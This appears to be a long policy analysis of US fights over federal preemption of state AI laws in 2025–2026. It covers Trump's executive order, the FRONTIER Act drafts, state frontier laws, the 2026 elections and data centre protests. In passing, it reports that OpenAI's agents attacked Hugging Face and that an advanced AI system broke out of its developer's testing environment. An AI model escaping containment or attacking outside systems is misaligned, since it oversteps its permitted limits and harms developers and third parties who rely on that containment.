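The opposition was still important. At least five Republicans resisted a clause that the White House's advisers wanted, and some who joined them late may have privately agreed. Bannon's pressure on Blackburn may have mattered, although by this count the ban would have lost 51 to 49 even without her. Her deal could have won over one or two of the others if it had survived. Most likely, a small group of determined Republicans made the ban unwinnable, and the rest then had no reason to defend it. Republican leaders didn't behave afterwards as if their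 whole party opposed preemption.

### The second attempt and the defence bill

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, proposed adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Trump backed him and called for one federal standard instead of a patchwork of 50, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

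As in July, the plan was to attach an unpopular measure to a bill that nobody wanted to block, but this time the votes were harder to find. The defence bill could be filibustered, so it needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from outside the Republican Party. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii on the Commerce Committee, called the idea "a poison pill". Greene again objected on behalf of the states.

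Objections began before Scalise had published a text. The lack of a text hardly mattered to a coalition trying to block the ban, especially as supporters had offered Democrats no federal rules in return. In early December, congressional leaders left the ban out of the defence bill.

### What the president could do alone

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Overriding those laws would have required an act of Congress or an agency rule based on powers Congress had granted. Without either, he could only direct his officials to use the powers they already had.

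He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force's existence doesn't change what companies must do under state law. For that to change, the Commerce Department first has to identify a law, then the Justice Department has to challenge it in court, and a judge has to block it. The government also needs a legal argument that doesn't depend on a federal AI statute, such as that the state is violating free speech.

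Trump's order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, but only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", as Lawfare quotes it. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. The restriction applies to about half of the fund, which was left over after states had planned their networks.

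That limit may matter. A lawyer or analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* questioned whether an AI condition was closely enough related to broadband, and whether it coerced the states. The order's drafters seem to have expected the first objection, since they asked officials to explain how differing state AI laws undermine BEAD-funded networks.

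Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. In effect, he was admitting that the order could not override those laws on its own. The exception would remove one of the main reasons people like Paxton had for opposing a ban.

### What the order had achieved by late 2026

The task force began work in January 2026. Its first target was Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law that Trump's order had singled out. The law required companies to take care that AI systems used in decisions such as hiring did not treat people unfairly because of race, sex or similar characteristics. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this was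 apparently the government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law since the order.

Colorado's legislators then replaced the law with a narrower one. Companies that use AI for important decisions no longer have to write a detailed risk policy or carry out long impact assessments, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The administration can claim only some of the credit, because Colorado had postponed the original law in 2025, before Trump signed his order, and its legislators were considering changes before xAI sued.

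The federal government has had less success in Minnesota. The state banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, and xAI sued in July 2026. The Justice Department filed a statement warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no side on whether the judge should block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He did not discuss whether the law was likely to be constitutional (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed.

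The administration chose a strange case for winning over the public, or even Republicans. Blackburn and Paxton had opposed the federal ban partly to protect laws of this kind.

The funding threat has mostly caused delay. Officials missed a March deadline for explaining how states could use the leftover money. In June, Arielle Roth, who runs the agency in charge, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September the agency announced plans for some of the remaining $21 billion but said further guidance would not come right away. At the end of that month, Republican and Democratic senators, including Susan Collins, were still asking for it, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

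However, a threat to withhold funding can deter legislators before anyone carries it out. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) describes legislators who hesitated over an AI bill because Missouri might lose $900 million. Nobody knows how many bills in other states were quietly dropped for the same reason.

Other states may test whether the federal government will enforce its funding conditions. In November 2026 California accepted $1.4 billion in federal broadband money and said it would keep its net neutrality laws, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally, even though the programme forbids such laws (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). A state could respond in the same way to a condition on AI laws.

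The order has not stopped states from legislating. Six months after it was issued, Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more, but with narrower bills. Levy connects the narrowing to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills, so Trump's order may have had little to do with it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). On 1 December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, reported that state AI regulation had expanded during the year.

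### Why the alliance held

An invented legislature of 100 members shows why such a mixed alliance could win in 2025, and what might break it. A proposal needs 51 votes, and the members belong to four blocs:

- Bloc A (40 votes) wants preemption.
- Bloc B (20 votes) wants to protect the power of the states.
- Bloc C (25 votes) wants strong federal rules on AI.
- Bloc D (15 votes) wants protection for workers.

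If bloc A proposes only preemption, it loses 60 to 40. The table shows what happens when blocs try to pass something together.

| Blocs | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 45 | Too few to pass anything |
| B and D | 35 | Too few to pass anything |
| C and D | 40 | Too few to pass anything |
| A and B | 60 | Enough votes, but preemption is exactly what B opposes |
| A and D | 55 | Could trade preemption for protection for workers |
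| A and C | 65 | Could trade preemption for strong federal rules |

No two blocs in the blocking alliance can pass a law without bloc A, but bloc A can reach a majority with any one of them if it has something to offer. Bloc C is the most promising partner because its members want a federal law but can't pass one with only 25 votes, and many would accept losing state laws if the federal law were strict enough. Bloc A needs only 11 of them.

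In July 2025 Cruz offered exemptions and a shorter ban, but no strong federal rules. Scalise offered none in November either. The alliance therefore never faced its hardest test, an offer of strong federal rules in exchange for a ban, and its success that year is little evidence of whether it could survive one. In 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed something closer to that trade. Their bill combined federal duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year ban on state laws aimed at AI development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

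MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and two allied groups collected more than 25,000 petitions urging a commission of House Democrats to reject federal preemption of state AI laws. The three organizations appealed to concerns about children, jobs and data centres together, which makes sense if the aim is to stop any one group from settling separately.

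Blocs B and D could also make bloc C a better offer by supporting federal rules that add protection for workers and leave states free to be stricter, much as states can set a minimum wage above the federal one. The three blocs have 60 votes for such a law. But ten defections would defeat it, and some members of bloc B may dislike federal rules almost as much as preemption.

### What the example leaves out

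Real legislators don't belong to a single bloc. Blackburn cared about children, musicians and privacy, and an exemption for one of these might have satisfied her more easily than a new federal law. Republicans in bloc B also want to support their president, so they may be easier to win over than the example suggests.

Members of the invented legislature vote on preemption alone, while the real House voted on it together with tax cuts. Whoever decides what goes into a bill can win votes for an unpopular measure from members who would have rejected it on its own, as happened with Greene. The real Congress also has two chambers, and the president can veto what they pass.

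If the filibuster means a proposal needs 60 votes, the trade with bloc D fails, and the trade with bloc C needs 20 of its 25 members instead of 11. This gives opponents of preemption a good deal of protection, unless its supporters can use a budget bill.

Trust may be the largest omission. A ban on state laws can take effect on the day the president signs it, while federal safety rules may take an agency years to write, and a later administration may not enforce them. Members of bloc C might like the trade in principle and still refuse it because they would have to accept the ban before the safety rules were in place.

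Delay also hurts some blocs more than others. While Congress is stuck, states keep passing laws, so companies have more to gain from preemption and might accept tougher federal rules to get it. But each new state law gives officials like Paxton another law to defend against preemption.

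## Federal and state bills: where the alliance divides

When Ted Cruz tried to save the ban on state AI laws in 2025, he offered its opponents exemptions and a shorter ban, but no federal safety rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such rules in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required regular audits of the largest developers. The groups that had defeated the 2025 ban had to decide whether to give up state laws in exchange for federal rules.

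### The June draft

The draft's main duties applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Each would have had to publish a plan for judging whether its models posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the plan would also have had to cover the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from models used only within the company. Breaking the rules could have cost a developer $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year.

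In return, states would have lost the power to pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people used them. The White House had made much the same distinction in March, when it argued that AI development was "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The draft would also have ended California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, a change that probably matters more to writers and musicians than to people worried about catastrophe.

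The House Democrats' commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, rejected the draft the day it was released, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state before the draft was public.

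Safety groups had more to gain from the draft than unions did, since it dealt directly with catastrophic risk. In the previous section's hypothetical legislature, supporters of strong federal rules were the most likely to trade away state laws. But Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control and still refused to give up state laws for it. He said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn a minimum level of protection into a maximum.

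Leading Republicans were not enthusiastic either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted preemption but said he would look to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for a bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, labour and civil society, but described the draft as the best chance yet for federal action. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

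### The July bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. It replaces the single revenue threshold with three tiers. The table follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Threshold | Duties |
|---|---|---|
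| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside verifier for continuing assessment |

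*The government would measure spending over the previous 36 months and count affiliated companies.*

A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, even if its model were as dangerous as any other company's.

The verifiers would be private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. They would assess whether, with a company's precautions in place, the expected benefits of its models outweighed the catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent danger would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after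 making a new finding. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

If a verifier thinks that a model's risks outweigh its benefits but that no disaster is close, the duty to alert the Secretary does not apply, and the company still decides whether to release the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to leaving that decision to a business that has strong reasons to go ahead. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

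The preemption clause became narrower but lost its three-year limit. States could no longer set their own requirements for frontier developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. They would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors and their rules on the use of AI. Their attorneys general could also help enforce the federal act. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

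Carson pointed out that preemption would take effect immediately, while a market of licensed verifiers would take years to develop. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the licensing rules, but organisations would then have to obtain licences and hire people who could judge a frontier model. California and New York could lose their laws well before anyone completed a federal assessment. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports outside auditing, wanted the state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready.

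That would be a fairly simple amendment, and several safety groups seemed willing to bargain over it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 53, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though with some flaws. Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a list of praise compiled by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Her office's *ICYMI* adds an endorsement from the consumer group Public Knowledge. Even so, Encode's response shows that a group can work for a state law and still consider a federal bill that would override it.

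Unions had less reason to support the July bill. The June draft included workforce provisions, but Obernolte and Trahan kept only the parts that concerned the Commerce Department. This made the bill easier for safety groups to support, but it offered unions little in exchange for the state powers they would lose. It was a sensible way to split the opposition if the sponsors could find enough votes without labour's allies. By September the bill was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

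In November Trahan revised the proposal again so that states could keep laws stronger than the federal rules. This answers Carson's complaint, because federal law would again be a minimum. But it also removes much of what the other side wanted from the deal. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the July bill, praising the June draft for preventing "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Under the November revision, Scalise would gain nothing, and a company would gain very little if it had to obey both the federal rules and a stricter California law.

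### The other federal proposals

Other members of Congress avoided some of this argument by asking for less or by leaving state laws in place. The table compares their main proposals with the Obernolte–Trahan ones, using the sponsors' summaries and Roll Call's September reporting.

| Proposal and sponsors | Main duty | Who tests or checks | Limits on state laws | Support and opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
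| Great American AI Act, June draft (Obernolte, R; Trahan, D) | Publish and follow safety frameworks | Outside auditors; a federal testing centre | Three-year suspension of laws on AI development | Opposed by unions, the House Democrats' commission and safety groups |
| FRONTIER Act, July (same sponsors) | Frameworks, incident reports and continuing assessment | Auditors and licensed private verifiers | Permanent ban on separate frontier rules; Trahan's November revision keeps stronger state laws | Encode and AVERI call it progress; Americans for Responsible Innovation wants changes |
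| Hawley (R)–Blumenthal (D) | Put advanced AI through federal tests, including for loss of control | Energy Department | None reported | Sponsors sought a vote in September; Republican leaders expected no early action |
| Lieu (D)–Moran (R) | Build a "kill switch" into powerful frontier models | Homeland Security could order shutdowns | None reported | Lieu urged colleagues to back it after the September warnings |
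| Thune (R)–Klobuchar (D) | Innovation and accountability rules, unpublished in September | Not settled publicly | Not settled publicly | Cruz is helping to write it; Cantwell was outside the talks |

Each of these pairs includes a Democrat and a Republican, which makes the lack of progress look odd. None of the bills in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own bill. A day later, ten House members urged their leaders to respond to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) shows that the signers included Obernolte and Trahan, but also Lieu and Foushee,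 whose commission had rejected the June draft.

They could sign the same letter because they were asking leaders to advance dozens of bipartisan bills, so nobody had to give up a favourite. They also did not have to agree on which agency should be in charge or which state laws should survive. Lieu had described the difficulty of legislating in June, when he said that in Congress "you have to build a consensus" of members and organisations.

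### Which officials to trust

Most of these bills would create a new power, but their sponsors would give it to different departments. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which already runs the national laboratories that maintain nuclear weapons. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns. Trahan told the Pro-Human Assembly that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than in the national security agencies.

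The June draft would have written into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing office. The Secretary of Commerce would have chosen a director to oversee evaluations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill relies instead on a new Under Secretary for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" and doubts that a capable person would run it.

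According to the essay, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. Sacks fears that a future official could suddenly start regulating small companies, and the restriction reassures them that this can't happen.

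The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official and issue any emergency order. The current Secretary answers to a president who has called the danger a hoax. A Democrat who supports strict rules might reasonably doubt that the Secretary would use the power, while a Republican might fear what a later Democratic appointee would do with it. Robert Kennedy's replacement of the vaccine committee shows how much can depend on who makes the appointments.

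Private verifiers would reduce the role of political appointees. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, who works at the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also likes that they could update their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards. But each company would choose and pay its own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities similarly paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another online essay, welcomes a clause that would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether the verifiers remained independent. A report may not be enough if a verifier's largest customer can leave for a more lenient competitor.

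### Congress or the president

In June the administration acted without waiting for a law when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, Lawfare reported. The Institute for Law & AI took the episode as proof that the country needed a transparent and lawful way to handle the risks from such models.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model but would also restrict how it did so. A federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The Secretary would have to publish conditions for lifting the order, justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one, and defend it in court if the company sued. Congress would receive a copy of every order. The restriction to emergency orders could be weaker in practice, because officials might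 still use export controls by citing some other danger.

Members of the alliance disagree about how much to restrain the president. Hawley approved of the administration's informal testing and wanted to "put a little more process around it". Bannon preferred executive action because Congress is slow. A Democrat who dislikes Trump's discretion over AI companies may value the bill's courtroom procedures as much as its safety rules, while Bannon might see those procedures as a way for lawyers to help the oligarchs.

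### Safety tests or broader limits

Testing AI for bioweapons risks or loss of control doesn't help a worker whose employer replaces her with software. According to MacKenzie, the petition against preemption from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners gathered over 3,000 signatures in the districts of the commission's three leaders. Carson said voters were mobilising for child safeguards, worker protections and limits on data centres. The FRONTIER Act offers none of these, though it doesn't stop Congress from adding them later, and Trahan called her bill "just the start".

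Bernie Sanders wants a much larger change. Besides his bill to ban superintelligence and his data centre moratorium with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, he announced in June that he would draft a bill giving the federal government a 50 percent stake in major AI companies. The government could use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, and might spend the income on Medicare, schools or payments to citizens. He argued that the public had earned a share because companies built AI from its writing, art and social media posts.

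Trump was also interested in public stakes. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", though he described a partnership with companies and didn't propose giving officials a veto. Public ownership could appeal to both Sanders's followers and Trump's, but it might make safety rules harder to pass. Sanders compared his fund to Alaska's, which pays each resident around $1,000 a year from oil and mining revenue. Those payments give voters a reason to want more drilling. A government that paid for Medicare with AI profits would similarly have a reason to keep the companies growing.

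### Competition with China

Houchin used China to argue for preemption in June, saying that fifty sets of state rules would leave America behind. In July, shortly after an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment, she used a similar argument for safety rules, saying that innovation and guardrails were "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since one federal set of rules could satisfy both, but they show that fear of China can be used to argue for regulation as well as against it.

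The argument about competition with China is much stronger against a pause. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said that America would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium. Sanders proposes a treaty that would pause development in both countries, but Bannon does not trust Beijing to keep one. A yearly audit would hardly slow a company that spends billions on development, so allies who disagree completely about China can support the FRONTIER Act's rules without resolving that disagreement, though they would have to resolve it to support a ban on superintelligence.

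### How California and New York passed their laws

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 owed more to negotiation among experts than to popular anger. After vetoing SB 1047, Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. In June 2025 the group recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Scott Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow much of this advice.

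Wiener also made substantial concessions. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and he dropped a plan for compulsory outside audits before the final vote. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but no official has to approve their models. Governor Newsom's own advisers had publicly supported these measures, which would have made a second veto awkward. Public support for AI rules probably helped, but it already existed when Newsom vetoed the first bill.

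New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, so it had plenty of Republican support. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, while more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged.

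Hochul instead negotiated with the bill's sponsors until the text was much closer to SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, versus 15 days in California, and gained an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Hochul signed the bill in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws.

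The parents' letter did not prevent the changes, though it may have made a veto harder. The near-unanimous Senate vote was also less powerful than it looked, because legislators could vote for a popular bill and leave the governor to deal with the companies. In both states, popular support probably helped ensure that a law passed, and private bargaining decided most of its contents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed its own frontier bill shortly before the June draft appeared.

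### What happened in Utah and Florida

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former Google employee, proposed a 2026 bill somewhat similar to SB 53. It would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. A state House committee approved it unanimously. In February, the White House told legislators in a memo that it was categorically opposed to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died when the session ended in March.

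Utah had regulated AI before without such a fight, for example with a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. The White House seems to have objected to a Republican state setting rules for frontier developers, even when the sponsor put child protection in the same bill. Trump's December order had promised to exempt child safety from its proposed federal law, but this didn't help Fiefia.

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an "AI Bill of Rights". The resulting bill included the parental consent rule for companion chatbots that had worried progressives at the Humans First meeting in New York. It passed the state Senate easily, but House Speaker Daniel Perez agreed with Trump that the federal government should regulate AI, and the state House let the bill die in the regular session. Perez and DeSantis had also been quarrelling for a year over budgets and taxes, so Trump's position may have given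 Perez a convenient reason to deny the governor a victory.

These bills had the populist advantages that SB 53 lacked. Their sponsors were Republicans, one of them a nationally known governor, who could talk about families and Big Tech without coming across as academics from California. But a few legislative leaders could keep a bill off the schedule even if voters supported it. To stop the Utah bill, the White House only had to convince Republican leaders that passing it would anger the president, and did not have to persuade anyone in the state that AI was safe.

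Four bills are too few to separate the effect of strategy from that of party, so they don't show that expert bargaining works and populism doesn't. California and New York have Democratic governors and legislatures, who lose nothing by defying Trump and may gain from it. A better comparison would be a Republican state that passed frontier rules after the kind of expert negotiation Newsom arranged, but none has.

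### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then expires, so Obernolte, Trahan and the others will have to reintroduce theirs. Thune and Johnson will no longer decide what reaches the floor. Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote on 19 November that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, after victories in states as conservative as Kansas and Mississippi.

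With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, which is plausible if Hawley and a few colleagues agree with the text. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of the House and 67 votes in the Senate, so 11 Republican senators would have to defy the president on a subject he has called a hoax.

Trump wants a federal AI law to preempt state laws. The easiest bill for him to sign would probably be one that the AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation would ask Democrats to reject. According to Roll Call, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, which implies that she might accept preemption if the standard were strong enough. In October she published principles that include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing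 role in AI safety framework* (2026). In the House, Lieu's commission promised the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, a framework by the end of the year.

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) describes AI regulation as a key part of his campaign. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that his plan includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and stronger export controls. He wants the American people, rather than "a small handful of tech leaders", to decide how AI develops.

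As majority leader in 2023, Schumer held closed meetings on AI for senators, with technology executives among the guests. Opponents can use this record against him. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the closed meetings a consequential mistake and want the next leader to work in public. Private meetings can help senators admit what they don't understand, but after a year of complaints about oligarchs deciding everything among themselves, such meetings would be easy to attack.

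The contest also involves a dispute over committees. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for leader to consider one too. Van Hollen prefers a joint House-Senate committee and stronger oversight by the existing committees. The debate is partly about speed, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

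A new committee could gather senators who understand the subject, but it matters whether they can write laws. Most joint committees can only study and advise. The main exception was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could send bills to both chambers from 1946 until Congress abolished its powers in 1977. It gave nuclear policy expert legislators, but critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it oversaw. Existing committees also have reasons to resist a new one. Cantwell, who would be in line to lead the Commerce Committee, might not welcome a rival panel just as she gained the power to move a bill.

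Hickenlooper also meant his committee to position Democrats "as the party Americans trust". He asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. If his party becomes known for that idea, Republican voters may decide that AI safety is a Democratic cause, as Merkley and Stecula found with climate change. Democrats still have potential Republican partners in Obernolte, Hawley and Moran. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs have also worked on an outline with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. These Republicans will find it harder to recruit colleagues if voting for an AI bill looks like helping the Democrats' 2028 campaign.

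## Data centre protests and the 2026 elections

Democrats who campaigned against the tech industry in 2026 talked more about household bills and corruption than about frontier models. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules for tech companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements attacking the industry (*The AI Election*, 2026). Most of these advertisements linked Big Tech and data centres to the cost of living or to bought influence in Washington. From 2020 to 2024, the group says, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech.

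### Why people fight the buildings

Unlike a frontier model, a data centre has a physical location and usually needs approval from local officials. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000) to oppose a billion-dollar project reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred of them spoke, and the meeting ran past two in the morning, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. By comparison, the largest AI safety protest in American history, held in San Francisco six months later, drew 200 people.

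The cost of electricity is probably the strongest complaint against data centres. Electricity prices rose 6.9 percent in 2025, and data centres accounted for roughly 40 percent of the growth in demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Prices also depend on the cost of fuel and ageing power lines, so data centres did not necessarily cause 40 percent of the increase. But utilities sometimes charge all their customers for network upgrades made for a data centre.

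Residents complain about water even more often. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned it. Understanding AI points out that data centres use little water compared with factories or farms, but that national comparison may not reassure residents of a town that depends on a few wells.

Data centres also take up a lot of land and employ few people. In Lordstown, Ohio, a developer wanted 133 acres of industrial land for a $3.6 billion project that would employ about 1,600 people at the peak of construction and 120 afterwards. The region had lost 40 percent of its manufacturing jobs in two decades, so residents had good reason to want new employers. But the council president said that 120 jobs did not justify using so much land (Niquette and Cook, 2025, *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried*).

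Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and they apply through companies that residents have never heard of. The applicant in Lordstown was Bristolville 25 Developer LLC. Projects can also go ahead after local officials reject them. When Saline Township in Michigan rejected a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, the developer sued, the township settled, and construction went ahead.

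All this makes a populist argument easy to believe. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, who said rural Texans saw the same people closing their schools and "giving billions to data centers". He was referring to Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

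### Who joins in and what they have stopped

Local campaigns bring together people who rarely cooperate in national politics. An organiser in Howell described goths with nose rings alongside grandmothers with walkers. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, helped ten cities and villages write limits on large data centres into their charters. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) notes that Black environmental organisers had fought over pollution and utility costs for years before the issue became popular.

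In August 2026, researchers at the University of Massachusetts surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that 65 percent opposed data centres in their own communities. Opposition was 76 percent among Democrats and 52 percent among Republicans, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life.

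Campaigners mostly ask officials to refuse to rezone land, impose a temporary ban, end tax breaks, or promise that data centres will pay for their own electricity. A council or utility commission can grant any of these requests without learning what AI systems can do.

The protests have stopped a good deal of construction. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all earlier quarters since 2023 combined. The energy news site Heatmap counted only cancellations and found that more than 25 projects, together worth over $50 billion, were cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Developers cancelled 40 percent of the projects that local people fought.

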